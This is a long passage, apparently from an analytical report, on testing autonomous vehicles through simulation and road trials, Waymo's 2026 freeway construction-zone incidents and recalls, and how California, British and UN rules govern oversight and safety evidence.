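In CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, the program exposed more than twice as many failures as choosing moments at random, and found them 2.5 times as fast. Naziri and Stocco consider the changes realistic because they stay within CARLA's limits. That seems too generous, since the program picks the steering angle at random from the whole permitted range, and real drivers seldom turn the wheel as far as it will go. Like adaptive stress testing, the program gives no crash rate, so developers have to judge which failures matter.

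### Replaying real crashes

Developers can avoid doubts about realism by starting from real crashes. In a 2021 study, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in and around Chandler, Arizona, then simulated each one again with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. When the software replaced the driver who had not started the crash, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

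The software's perfect score in place of the drivers who had started the crashes is weaker evidence of skill than its 82%. Software that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights removes the cause of many fatal crashes before any skill is necessary. To score 82%, the software had to respond to somebody else's mistakes.

Waymo later tested NIEON, its model of an attentive human driver, on crashes from the same set. In results published in 2022, the model driver avoided 62.5% of them and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The software had replaced the responding driver in only 39 simulations in the earlier study, so the gap of 12.5 percentage points is at most five crashes. Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark in its wider collision-avoidance tests, which draw on human crash records, its own test driving and expert judgement. The software has to do at least as well as the model driver across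 a group of similar scenarios, but not in every scenario.

Human crashes provide good tests for the dangers that human drivers create but poor ones for failures peculiar to software, such as dragging a pedestrian while pulling over. Waymo's simulations did not prevent its cars from driving into closed freeway construction zones in 2026. A reconstruction also includes the vehicles' paths and speeds but not what a camera or lidar sensor would have recorded, so it is easier to test whether the software can avoid the crash than whether it can detect the other vehicle in time.

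### Does the simulator test perception?

Many simulators give the planner the true position of every pedestrian and vehicle. The tests by Feng and colleagues were similar, even on the track, where the Lincoln carried cameras, radar and lidar but received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio. The estimated crash rate would have been the same even if the car's detector had been unable to recognise a truck.

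Koren and colleagues added random errors to the car's measurements, which is a harder test than giving the car a perfect list of objects. But these errors only slightly change a pedestrian's measured position or speed. They never make the car miss her entirely or classify her as a bicycle. A simulation that listed Herzberg as a pedestrian throughout would not have exposed the fault in Uber's software, which lost her past positions only when it reclassified her.

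A perception error model adds such mistakes to the simulation without any images. It changes the true list of objects into the list the perception system would probably have produced, with some objects missing, misplaced or wrongly classified. Engineers fit the model to recordings in which people have marked the true objects. The errors should depend on where an object is, what it is and how much of it is hidden, because detectors miss distant, small and partly hidden people more often.

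The errors also have to persist realistically over time. Suppose a detector takes ten readings a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of them. If every miss is independent, the chance of missing her for a whole second is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If instead each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%. The miss rate is 10% in both cases, but a simulator that treated misses as independent would show almost no crashes from missed pedestrians. When Piazzoni and colleagues (2023) imitated the perception of Apollo, an open-source driving program, they therefore used a model with memory, in which the chance of an error depends on what happened just before.

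These models take little compute to run, and engineers can combine them with importance sampling by making perception errors more common and weighting the crashes to correct for this. They are useful for finding which errors the planner can tolerate. But a model fitted to recordings contains only errors that somebody has already recorded and labelled. It would not predict that reflective strips can cause the perception system to miss a pedestrian unless the recordings included people wearing them.

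To find new perception errors, the simulator has to produce sensor data and pass it to the real perception system. One way is to draw the scene with computer graphics, as a video game does, and calculate the matching lidar returns. Another is to rebuild a real street from recordings and render it from positions the camera never occupied. In 2026 Waymo described a generative model that makes artificial camera images and lidar data, including for events its cars have hardly ever recorded.

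Such a model could help with the rare objects that are hardest to record. But a generator learns from recordings what children in the rain look like, so it is probably least accurate where recordings are scarce, which is also where developers most need the test. When a detector fails on a generated scene, engineers can inspect the scene and judge whether it is realistic. They have less reason to do so when the detector passes, although the generator may have left out the glare or shadow that would have caused a failure.

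### Do simulated results hold on the road?

Running the same scenario in the simulator and with a real car measures the gap directly. Daniel Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 with a small number of scenarios, mostly involving pedestrians, on a test track in California. Roughly three-fifths of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than nine-tenths of those that were safe in simulation were safe there too. Failures that occur only in simulation waste engineers' time, but a scenario that is safe only in simulation is more serious because engineers may never test it again.

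In *VP-AutoTest*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2025) built such comparisons into a test site. Real test cars share the track with dummies, foam-covered robot vehicles and virtual traffic. The researchers compare the results with fully real drives, then add physical objects to scenarios where the two differ and virtual ones where they match. This puts the expensive tests where the simulator is least reliable. But the cars receive the positions of virtual vehicles over a data link, as the Lincoln did, so only the physical objects test their sensors.

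People who test these systems professionally have similar doubts. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in Europe and Asia for *In the Driver's Seat*. The interviewees judge a simulator by whether it is good enough for a particular purpose, so one that is adequate for testing braking decisions may be useless for testing cameras. They said perception is especially hard to simulate, because lighting, shadows, materials and reflections affect the sensors and take a lot of resources to reproduce. Rebuilding streets from recordings has made simulations more realistic, but reflections and objects that bend or change shape remain difficult.

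The network tested in simulation can also differ from the one that runs in the car. One engineer said that a network may behave differently after developers compress it to fit the vehicle's hardware. Testing only the original network therefore leaves the version customers use untested. The interviewees' remedy is to repeat the simulations with the compressed version.

None of the nine described an established method for deciding when a set of scenarios is complete or realistic enough. They stop testing for various reasons, such as meeting preset requirements, covering enough scenarios or reaching a mileage target without surprises. Two said they rely partly on experience, and two said that time and money limit how much they test. The researchers found seven of the nine through their own contacts, and none of the nine worked in the United States, so the study cannot show how common these views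 are. The nine companies' lack of a settled stopping rule is nevertheless consistent with ISO 21448, which sets no number either.

With importance sampling, engineers can stop simulating once the estimated crash rate is precise enough, provided that the traffic model is right and the simulator includes the car's perception errors. A practical way to check both conditions is to compare near misses in simulation and on the road, because they are far more common than crashes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a simulator predicts 50 near misses in 100,000 miles and a small test fleet records 90 over the same distance. Chance alone would almost never produce such a difference. The developer would know that the simulator is wrong about the traffic or the car, and should not trust its estimate of the crash rate until engineers have found out why.

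## Waymo in freeway construction zones, 2026: failures that returned after a fix

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars drove into closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times. Waymo changed its software or its operations three times to stop this, and more cars entered closed lanes after each change. On 11 November California barred the company from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways.

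Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that experts wonder why freeways now seem to be the hardest roads for self-driving cars. Freeways were supposed to be easy because they have no crosswalks, traffic lights or oncoming traffic. Construction partly explains the difficulty because it puts people on foot beside fast traffic and changes the lanes overnight, so they no longer match the car's stored map.

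### The first entries and the June recall

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and entered construction zones. Road authorities had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have known about them beforehand. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars get information about closures and respond to them.

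On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the causes. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, said in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway.

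Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars, which was every car with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. On the recall form, it left the cause field blank and wrote in the defect description that the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. This wording does not make clear whether the seven Bay Area cars all failed for the same reason.

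The first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the planned improvements only in general terms. The 2 July version lists them. New software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and to let remote assistants do more once a car has entered a zone.

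Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, and all the cars had the software by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow.

### Closed lanes again

The entries resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The eight presumably include the entries by three cars into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates those three entries to 5 November.

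The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on a freeway with every lane open, so that improvement may not have applied.

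Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The wording suggests that the update steered cars away from closures rather than improving how they recognised them. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

| Waymo's change | What followed |
|---|---|
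| After 20 April: better awareness of freeway closures and response to them | 18 May: seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 16–29 June: new software, earlier identification of planned closures, more remote assistance | 1 October to 6 November: eight entries |
| 6 November: update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | 9 November: three entries |

The listed entries were about as frequent after the June repair as before it, with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The repair may still have helped. Waymo had added freeway service in Miami and Austin by the autumn, so its cars may have passed many more closures, and in its June filing it mentioned "other events" that it did not list. Outsiders cannot calculate whether the rate fell without knowing the number of freeway miles driven or closures passed.

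The summer gap is also hard to interpret. At the rate seen from 1 October to 6 November, there would have been about 21 entries between 25 June and the end of September. There may have been few because Waymo was driving little on freeways, or because the closures that summer resembled those the engineers had studied. A later software release could also have brought the problem back, as one release had introduced the school-bus fault. The public record does not show which of these happened, and each would need a different remedy.

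The California DMV imposed its restriction on 11 November and announced it on 17 November. The agency called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the company's cars kept entering zones where people were working. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 cars with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, so the problem does not seem tied to one generation of hardware. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company was still working on a remedy. In the meantime it is keeping the cars off freeways.

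Waymo filed a second recall the same day, after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. The recall concerns cars that fail to stay stopped for hand signals, which suggests that the software did not keep the instruction in memory long enough. Waymo had finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November.

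### Detecting a hazard and stopping for it

Better recognition alone may not keep a car out of danger, as another Waymo recall from the same spring shows. On 20 April an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed, but drove on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas.

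The software had detected the hazard, but the car responded wrongly. Slowing down makes sense for a puddle, and stopping on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash. But a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed, so driving on slowly gives poor protection. The car's sensors may also have been unable to tell how deep the water was, since the surface can look much the same over a dip as over flat road.

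Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. On the day of the incident, it restricted their driving in weather and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads while it developed a permanent remedy. In May, according to CBS News, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. Either the restrictions missed some floods, or the flooded streets were slower ones they did not cover.

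The freeway failures may combine uncertain recognition with a poor choice between hazards. Waymo has not published how its planner makes that choice, so the following example is invented. A truck cuts in ahead of the car, and crews have closed the next lane with cones. The software gives each option a penalty and selects the option with the lower one. Braking hard behind the truck has a penalty of 40. Entering a closed lane has a penalty of 100, but the software estimates only a 30% chance that the lane is closed, so it multiplies 100 by 0.3 and gets a penalty of 30. The car therefore changes lanes and drives in among the workers.

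Engineers can keep the car from entering the closed lane in two ways. If they improve recognition until the software assigns a 90% probability to the closure, the expected penalty for changing lanes rises to 90. If they instead double the penalty for entering a closed lane, the expected penalty rises to 60. Either fix would pass a test that replayed the same closure.

Suppose the car with the doubled penalty meets a closure where the cones stand further apart, and the software estimates only a 15% probability that the lane is closed. The expected penalty is 15% of 200, which is 30 again, so the car enters. A penalty of 1,000 would prevent that too. But if a single stray cone beside an open lane led the software to estimate a 5% probability of a closure, the expected penalty for that lane would be 50, and the car would brake hard in fast traffic when it could safely have changed lanes.

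A real planner is more complicated but has the same trade-off. Tests of the fix therefore have to include both closures that look different from the original one and open roads with a few misleading objects.

### Why testing may have missed it

The recall reports show when the cars entered the zones and what Waymo changed. They do not describe the tests Waymo ran before it first offered freeway rides to the public or before it returned to freeways, so any explanation of why those tests missed the problem is an inference.

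Construction layouts are temporary and varied. Crews space cones differently, park their trucks in different places, and may close a ramp, a lane or the whole road. Police may be present, and the layout can change during one night as the work moves. Neither recorded drives nor a simulator is likely to contain all of these layouts.

Unlike a wall, a row of cones also has gaps. If the cones stand 30 metres apart, a car at 65 mph passes about one a second and can easily drive between two of them without touching either. A person sees the row as a barrier, but software that detects every cone as a separate object may treat the gaps as open road. A car that drove through one would still pass a test that checked only whether it detected the cones, or only whether it hit any.

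When a whole fleet shares a fault, one unusual closure can be dangerous many times in a night. If 100 people drive past a confusing closure and each has an independent 1% chance of entering it, about one will enter. But if the layout reliably causes a particular version of the software to make that mistake, every passing car that runs it will enter. If a Waymo passes every ten minutes and the company needs an hour to notice the first entry and redirect the rest, six more cars will follow. That would make seven, the same number as in the Bay Area on 18 May, though the actual intervals between those cars are not public.

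This suggests testing the company's response as well as the car. Staff could simulate one car entering a closed lane and time how long the company takes to stop sending others there. Such a test could help protect workers from the next six cars, though not from the first.

Repeated incidents also make the evidence for a repair look stronger than it is. The 13 incidents in the June recall report happened on three days and may have involved only a few different layouts. Even if repaired software avoided all 13 in simulation, that could be weak evidence that it would handle the next closure. Uber and Cruise had likewise used simulation to show that repaired software would handle the crash that prompted the repair.

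### Would a driver have prevented the entries?

Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of The Verge, thinks most human drivers would have had no trouble in these situations. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), he says one car rolled through a construction site without braking. The timing supports his view, because if the first cones are visible from 200 metres, a driver at 65 mph has almost seven seconds to stay out of the closed lane. A driver who reacted late could still brake and leave the zone.

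But drivers who have enough time to respond don't always do so. In more than half of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. Waymo's trained and monitored specialists would probably do better than the car owners in those crashes, but they too would have long uneventful stretches. If Waymo's cars made 25,000 freeway trips a week in the autumn, the 11 entries would amount to about one in 13,000 trips, and a specialist who supervised 20 trips a day would wait some 650 working days for one. Cones and flashing lights do at least warn a bored driver, unlike a sudden swerve.

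A remote assistant is a poor substitute at that speed. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 150 metres while an assistant takes five seconds to answer, compared with about 9 metres during a 0.3-second delay on the data link, the problem Hawkins points to. A car that did not recognise the closure may not have asked for help. Assistants are more useful after the car has stopped, when they can help it leave the zone.

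Waymo says the closed-lane events involved no collisions or injuries, and Potter reports that it called them "largely isolated incidents". The absence of injuries matters, and it may partly reflect the cars' ability to avoid people and equipment even in a closed lane. But 11 entries are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. If each entry independently had a 24% chance of injuring someone, there would still be about a 5% chance of no injuries across all 11. The true risk could be far lower. The entries were also not independent, since three of the cars drove into the same closure on US 101.

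Waymo's general safety record does not fill this gap, because its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Twenty-four cars entered closed lanes in seven months, several on the same night, so the incidents do not look isolated. A car at 65 mph needs about 60 metres to stop even with hard braking, and a worker behind a row of cones has reason to expect traffic to stay on the other side.

The argument for a human driver is therefore strong on freeways while the fault remains, but it does not extend to the city streets where Waymo has a long record of driving without one. California's order makes roughly the same distinction. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to the permits for deployment and driverless testing, so testing with a person at the wheel still appears to be allowed. The Los Angeles Times does not mention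 that exception when it describes the testing ban. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, but Engadget reports that such tests would be outside California.

### How to verify the next repair

Before the DMV lifts the restriction, Waymo must provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has not published how many miles or closures would be enough.

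Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 10,000 closures. By the zero-failure rule, the cars would have to pass about 30,000 closures without entering any. Fifty test cars that each passed ten closures a night would need 60 nights. The closures would also have to differ from one another, and few developers could find that many distinct layouts in two months. Most of the variety would therefore have to come from simulation, with real closures used to check the simulator.

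The engineers should also set aside some known failures while they develop the fix. For example, they could develop it using only recordings from the Bay Area and then test it on the Phoenix entries. Success there would be better evidence that the fix works than success on the closures they had studied, but Waymo could run this test only once, because the engineers would then be familiar with the Phoenix cases too.

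Specialists at the wheel make road tests safer, but a careful specialist will take over before the car enters a closed lane, so the log will show that the car stayed out even if the software was about to drive in. Waymo would have to simulate what the car would have done after each takeover, as it did for its early tests in Phoenix, and count every predicted entry into a closed lane as a failure. It could then give the DMV the number of different closures its cars had passed and the number they would have entered without a specialist.

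## What the law requires of human overseers and of tests: California, the United Kingdom and the United Nations

In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but still allowed them on city streets. Rules the agency finalised in April allow such partial restrictions. Britain's Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and a United Nations forum adopted worldwide rules in June 2026. The three sets of rules differ on who must oversee a car and who is responsible for its driving, but all depend heavily on evidence that the manufacturer prepares.

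| Law | Who must oversee the car | Who answers for the driving | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A test driver at first, later remote staff | Courts decide; the company must prove it can pay | Test miles, a safety case and regular data |
| Great Britain | A "user-in-charge" in the car, or a licensed operator | Mainly the company behind the software | That the car is as safe as a careful and competent driver |
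| United Nations | Depends on the system and on national law | Left to national law | A safety case, a safety management system, tests and monitoring |
| United States (federal) | Nobody in particular | Courts decide | The maker's own certificate that the vehicle meets equipment standards |

### California's three stages

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers two kinds of test permit, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers deployment, which means driving outside a test programme.

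| Permit | In the driver's seat | Public-road miles needed first (cars) | Same, for heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | None | None |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a test driver | 500,000 with a test driver |
| Driverless deployment | Nobody | Another 50,000 without one | Another 500,000 without one |

Companies cannot charge passengers during testing. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

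Driving 50,000 miles can expose common faults but shows little about how often a fleet causes injuries. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about two hours. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet that matched this benchmark would have a 71% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a fleet with twice that rate would have a 51% chance.

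The company must also describe its safety case, covering broken parts, the limits of working parts, machine learning, cybersecurity and daily operations. The California DMV may consult outside experts. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency prescribes no single standard because none covers the whole field, and that it wants a description of the evidence because the full evidence may be too technical and bulky. This makes the review manageable, but officials may miss a weak test if the company describes it well. The description "may include" how the tests cover unknown hazards, but this is optional, even though those hazards are the hardest to find.

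A company must apply again and drive another 25,000 test miles before it adds a new type of road, a new area or a new vehicle model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. A new software release does not by itself require a new application, so Waymo would not have needed one just to release the August 2025 software that sent cars past stopped school buses.

During the first stage, the test driver must watch the road and the software and be able to take over immediately. Drivers need three years with a valid licence, at most one penalty point, and training that includes recovering from dangerous situations. But the rules for test drivers do not require a camera to monitor their attention or a second person in the car, and they limit working hours only for heavy trucks. Uber adopted all three measures after the Tempe crash. A company can include them in its safety case, but the state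 could have made at least the camera compulsory, since it is cheap and Uber's recordings showed how useful it can be.

### Remote staff and the thirty-second telephone line

When no one is in the driver's seat, the company must keep a communication link to the car and monitor it continuously. A remote driver needs a state permit and the same kind of driving record as a test driver, and the company must explain how it will prevent fatigue. A remote assistant needs a valid licence and training for each type of request. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the DMV first proposed requiring permits for both jobs. The agency also rewrote its definitions of both jobs after companies objected that the definitions did not match industry standards.

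According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV told a legislative committee that foreign licences satisfy the licensing requirement for assistants. Waymo can therefore keep using assistants in the Philippines.

Remote drivers and assistants must both be able to stop the car where it is and hold it there. Such a command would have been unlikely to help in the Cruise crash, where the pullover lasted only seven seconds. The safety case must also give the average and longest signal delays and describe what the assistant can see, but it does not have to state how often assistants answer wrongly. Waymo had already trained and certified its assistants for each type of question before one of them gave the wrong answer in Austin, so these rules alone would probably not have prevented that error.

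The emergency rules respond more directly to past failures. During the San Francisco power failure, a dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's line. Since 1 July 2026, companies with driverless cars must run a telephone line for the emergency services and answer it within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. Officials can also send a message that closes an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This deadline applies only to the instruction, so a car stuck in a jam may take much longer to leave.

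### What companies must report

Companies testing in California used to report every disengagement, meaning each time a failure or safety concern ended automated driving. The DMV dropped these reports because they included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave it little insight into safety.

Companies now report takeovers that respond to a "system failure", even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened. The rules define such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the software from driving reliably. If a detector with no broken parts misses a pedestrian and the test driver brakes, the company could argue that the system worked as designed and report nothing. The DMV could answer that the definition includes "degraded" performance. The DMV should settle whether companies must report these takeovers, because the takeovers are the most direct evidence of flaws that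 remain in the software after testing, and ISO wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for failures of this kind.

During testing, companies also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, along with the object the software identified as the reason for braking. These reports should reveal cars that brake when nothing is there, but not cars that fail to detect a pedestrian.

A third kind of report covers immobilisations, which the rules define as stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or drives it away. People had to move Waymo's cars only about 60 times during the San Francisco power failure, so most of the nearly 1,600 long stops would probably not count, though they would have if the rules had used a threshold in minutes.

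Police officers in California can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that officers in San Bruno saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no set penalty, and the California State Assembly paper points out that nobody has said what the DMV will do with it.

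The DMV's power to restrict permits matters more. With it, the DMV can shrink a fleet, limit where, when and in what weather the fleet drives, or order the company to put a test driver back in the car. In August 2023 the DMV could only suspend or revoke permits, so it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

These rules leave fault in a crash to the courts, which apply ordinary liability law. During testing, a company must show that it can pay $5 million in damages.

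### Great Britain: the user-in-charge and the licensed operator

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. By this definition, a Tesla owner supervising FSD would still be the driver, and so would a safety driver like the one in Tempe. The Act also lets the government restrict marketing terms that could make people think a car that needs supervision drives itself.

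A car that meets the definition may have a user-in-charge, a person inside who is in a position to take control but is not driving. That person cannot be prosecuted for how the software drives, for example if it runs a red light, but must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The company that obtained the car's authorisation is responsible for how it drives, and regulators can order the company to correct a fault, fine it or withdraw the authorisation.

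The user loses this protection if the car issues a "transition demand", a request to take over, and the time allowed runs out. The Act requires enough time for the user to prepare, and the car must cope safely if the user does nothing. If a car allowed ten seconds, the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, who needed more than 25 seconds to take over, would become legally responsible for the car more than 15 seconds before driving it.

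If nobody inside the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must take responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act leaves most of the detail, such as the number and qualifications of remote staff, to later regulations.

Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays injured people without their first having to find out whether the software or a person was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. This addresses Elish's concern about blame better than anything in California's rules, because it protects both the victim and a user who had no real control. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, which could apply to reports like Cruise's that omitted the dragging.

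The Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver but harder to measure, because nobody knows the crash rate of careful drivers. A company could compare its software with a model of an attentive driver, as Waymo does with NIEON, but the result would depend heavily on who designs the model and whether the modelled driver slows down near schools.

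The principles must also specify whether a good average safety record can excuse a particular weakness. A fleet that injures very few people but regularly passes stopped school buses might meet the standard overall, although no careful driver would do that.

Much of the system still depends on secondary rules. In 2025 the government consulted on the safety principles and on permits for passenger services, and announced that small pilots of driverless taxis and buses could begin in spring 2026. It planned to bring the whole Act into operation, including the full authorisation and operator licensing system, in the second half of 2027.

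### The United Nations: examining the maker as well as the car

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking them (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

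The forum adopted two versions because countries regulate cars in two ways. The UN Regulation suits countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. When one of these countries approves a vehicle type under the regulation, the others that apply it accept the approval. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, but each country has to write it into its own law.

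Both versions use the same kinds of evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed Global Technical Regulation, lists them:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and dealing with risks;
- simulation, track tests and tests on real roads;
- a safety case showing that the software can do all of the driving safely;
- monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use.

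A vehicle approval authority would audit the company's procedures and check its safety case, using tests to verify the claims. According to a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This reduces the risk that carmakers will design for a fixed test, a concern Kidd and Spivey raised about pedestrian dummies.

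Two authorities can read the same safety case and disagree about whether it is good enough. A company can apply to the more lenient one, and other countries would then have to accept the approval. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, which includes advice on judging whether a simulator is credible, may reduce such differences, but it adds no obligations.

The rules govern the vehicle and its maker, while national law still decides whether someone has to be in the vehicle, what qualifications remote staff need and who pays after a crash. Older vehicle regulations also need changes, often because their writers assumed every car would have a driver. By June 2026, experts had proposed 92 amendments to 88 of these regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

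A new UN regulation normally enters into force some months after adoption, so there is no record yet of how well this one works. The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning, not "the definitive validation" of the technology.

### How a safety case argues that testing is enough

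California and the UN both require a safety case, but neither specifies how many tests it must contain. The best-known guide to writing one is UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the safety organisation UL first published in 2020. Koopman led the drafting. The standard sets no minimum mileage or pass mark. It lists topics and hazards, and the company must address each one or explain why it can be left out. It also requires a review by someone independent of the people who wrote the case.

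A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. Suppose a company claims its car stops for pedestrians when the sun is low. Its safety case might divide this claim into three parts.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians at least 40 metres away | Track tests in low sun | The testers used only adult dummies |
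| It brakes in time once it has detected them | Simulation | The simulator assumes a dry road |
| The tests covered the sun angles the car will meet | Recordings from the service area | All the recordings date from summer |

The last claim uses the passed tests to argue that the testing was sufficient, which gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge. The company then chooses a measurement that would reveal an error before anyone gets hurt, such as the share of pedestrians the car first detects when they are already within its stopping distance. UL 4600 calls such a measurement a safety performance indicator. If the share on real roads is higher than the safety case allows, part of the argument is wrong and the company has to revise it.

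Reviewers who find every claim in a long argument convincing may still overestimate the argument as a whole. If the argument rests on 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 82%.

The more serious objection is that people write safety cases to reach a conclusion they have already chosen. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but in 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger. UL 4600's independent review and continuing measurements are sensible protections against this, but they work only if the reviewer can see the underlying tests and the company does not control the reviewer's next contract. California's rules allow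 but do not require outside experts to take part.

### Approval before use or recalls afterwards

Since 1966, American federal law has let carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA writes standards for equipment such as brakes and lights, and the maker declares that the car meets them. The agency can test cars already on sale and press for a recall. No federal standard specifies how well automated software must drive, so California's deployment form asks companies to certify that their driving systems meet federal standards, "if any".

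Supporters of self-certification argue that requiring approval would delay cars that could save lives, and that an agency would always be examining old software. Waymo's record on city streets provides some support for the first argument. The second is also reasonable, because a company that has to wait months for approval of each release would also have to wait months to fix a dangerous fault.

Supporters of approval reply that a recall comes after the public has been exposed to the failure, as with the school buses in Atlanta and Austin. The California State Assembly paper cites a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, in which 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The poll is evidence of public opinion and does not show whether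 approval prevents crashes.

Requiring a permit does not guarantee safety. California had granted permits to both Cruise and Waymo before the failures that led it to restrict them. But an agency can quickly withdraw or change a permit. In October 2021 a test car belonging to Pony.ai, a self-driving company, hit a road divider less than 2.5 seconds after a rounding error had shut down its software. NHTSA accepted a recall of three vehicles and a code fix. The DMV withdrew the company's permit and later reinstated it on condition that a safety driver was in the car. The recall corrected one fault, while the safety driver requirement also gave some protection against faults that nobody had found.

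The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would require makers to prepare a safety case but would not make them wait for NHTSA's approval. It would also raise the number of cars without standard controls that each maker may sell under exemption from 2,500 to 90,000 a year. A compulsory safety case would improve on the present law if NHTSA has the staff to read it before something goes wrong.

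### How many people should the law require?

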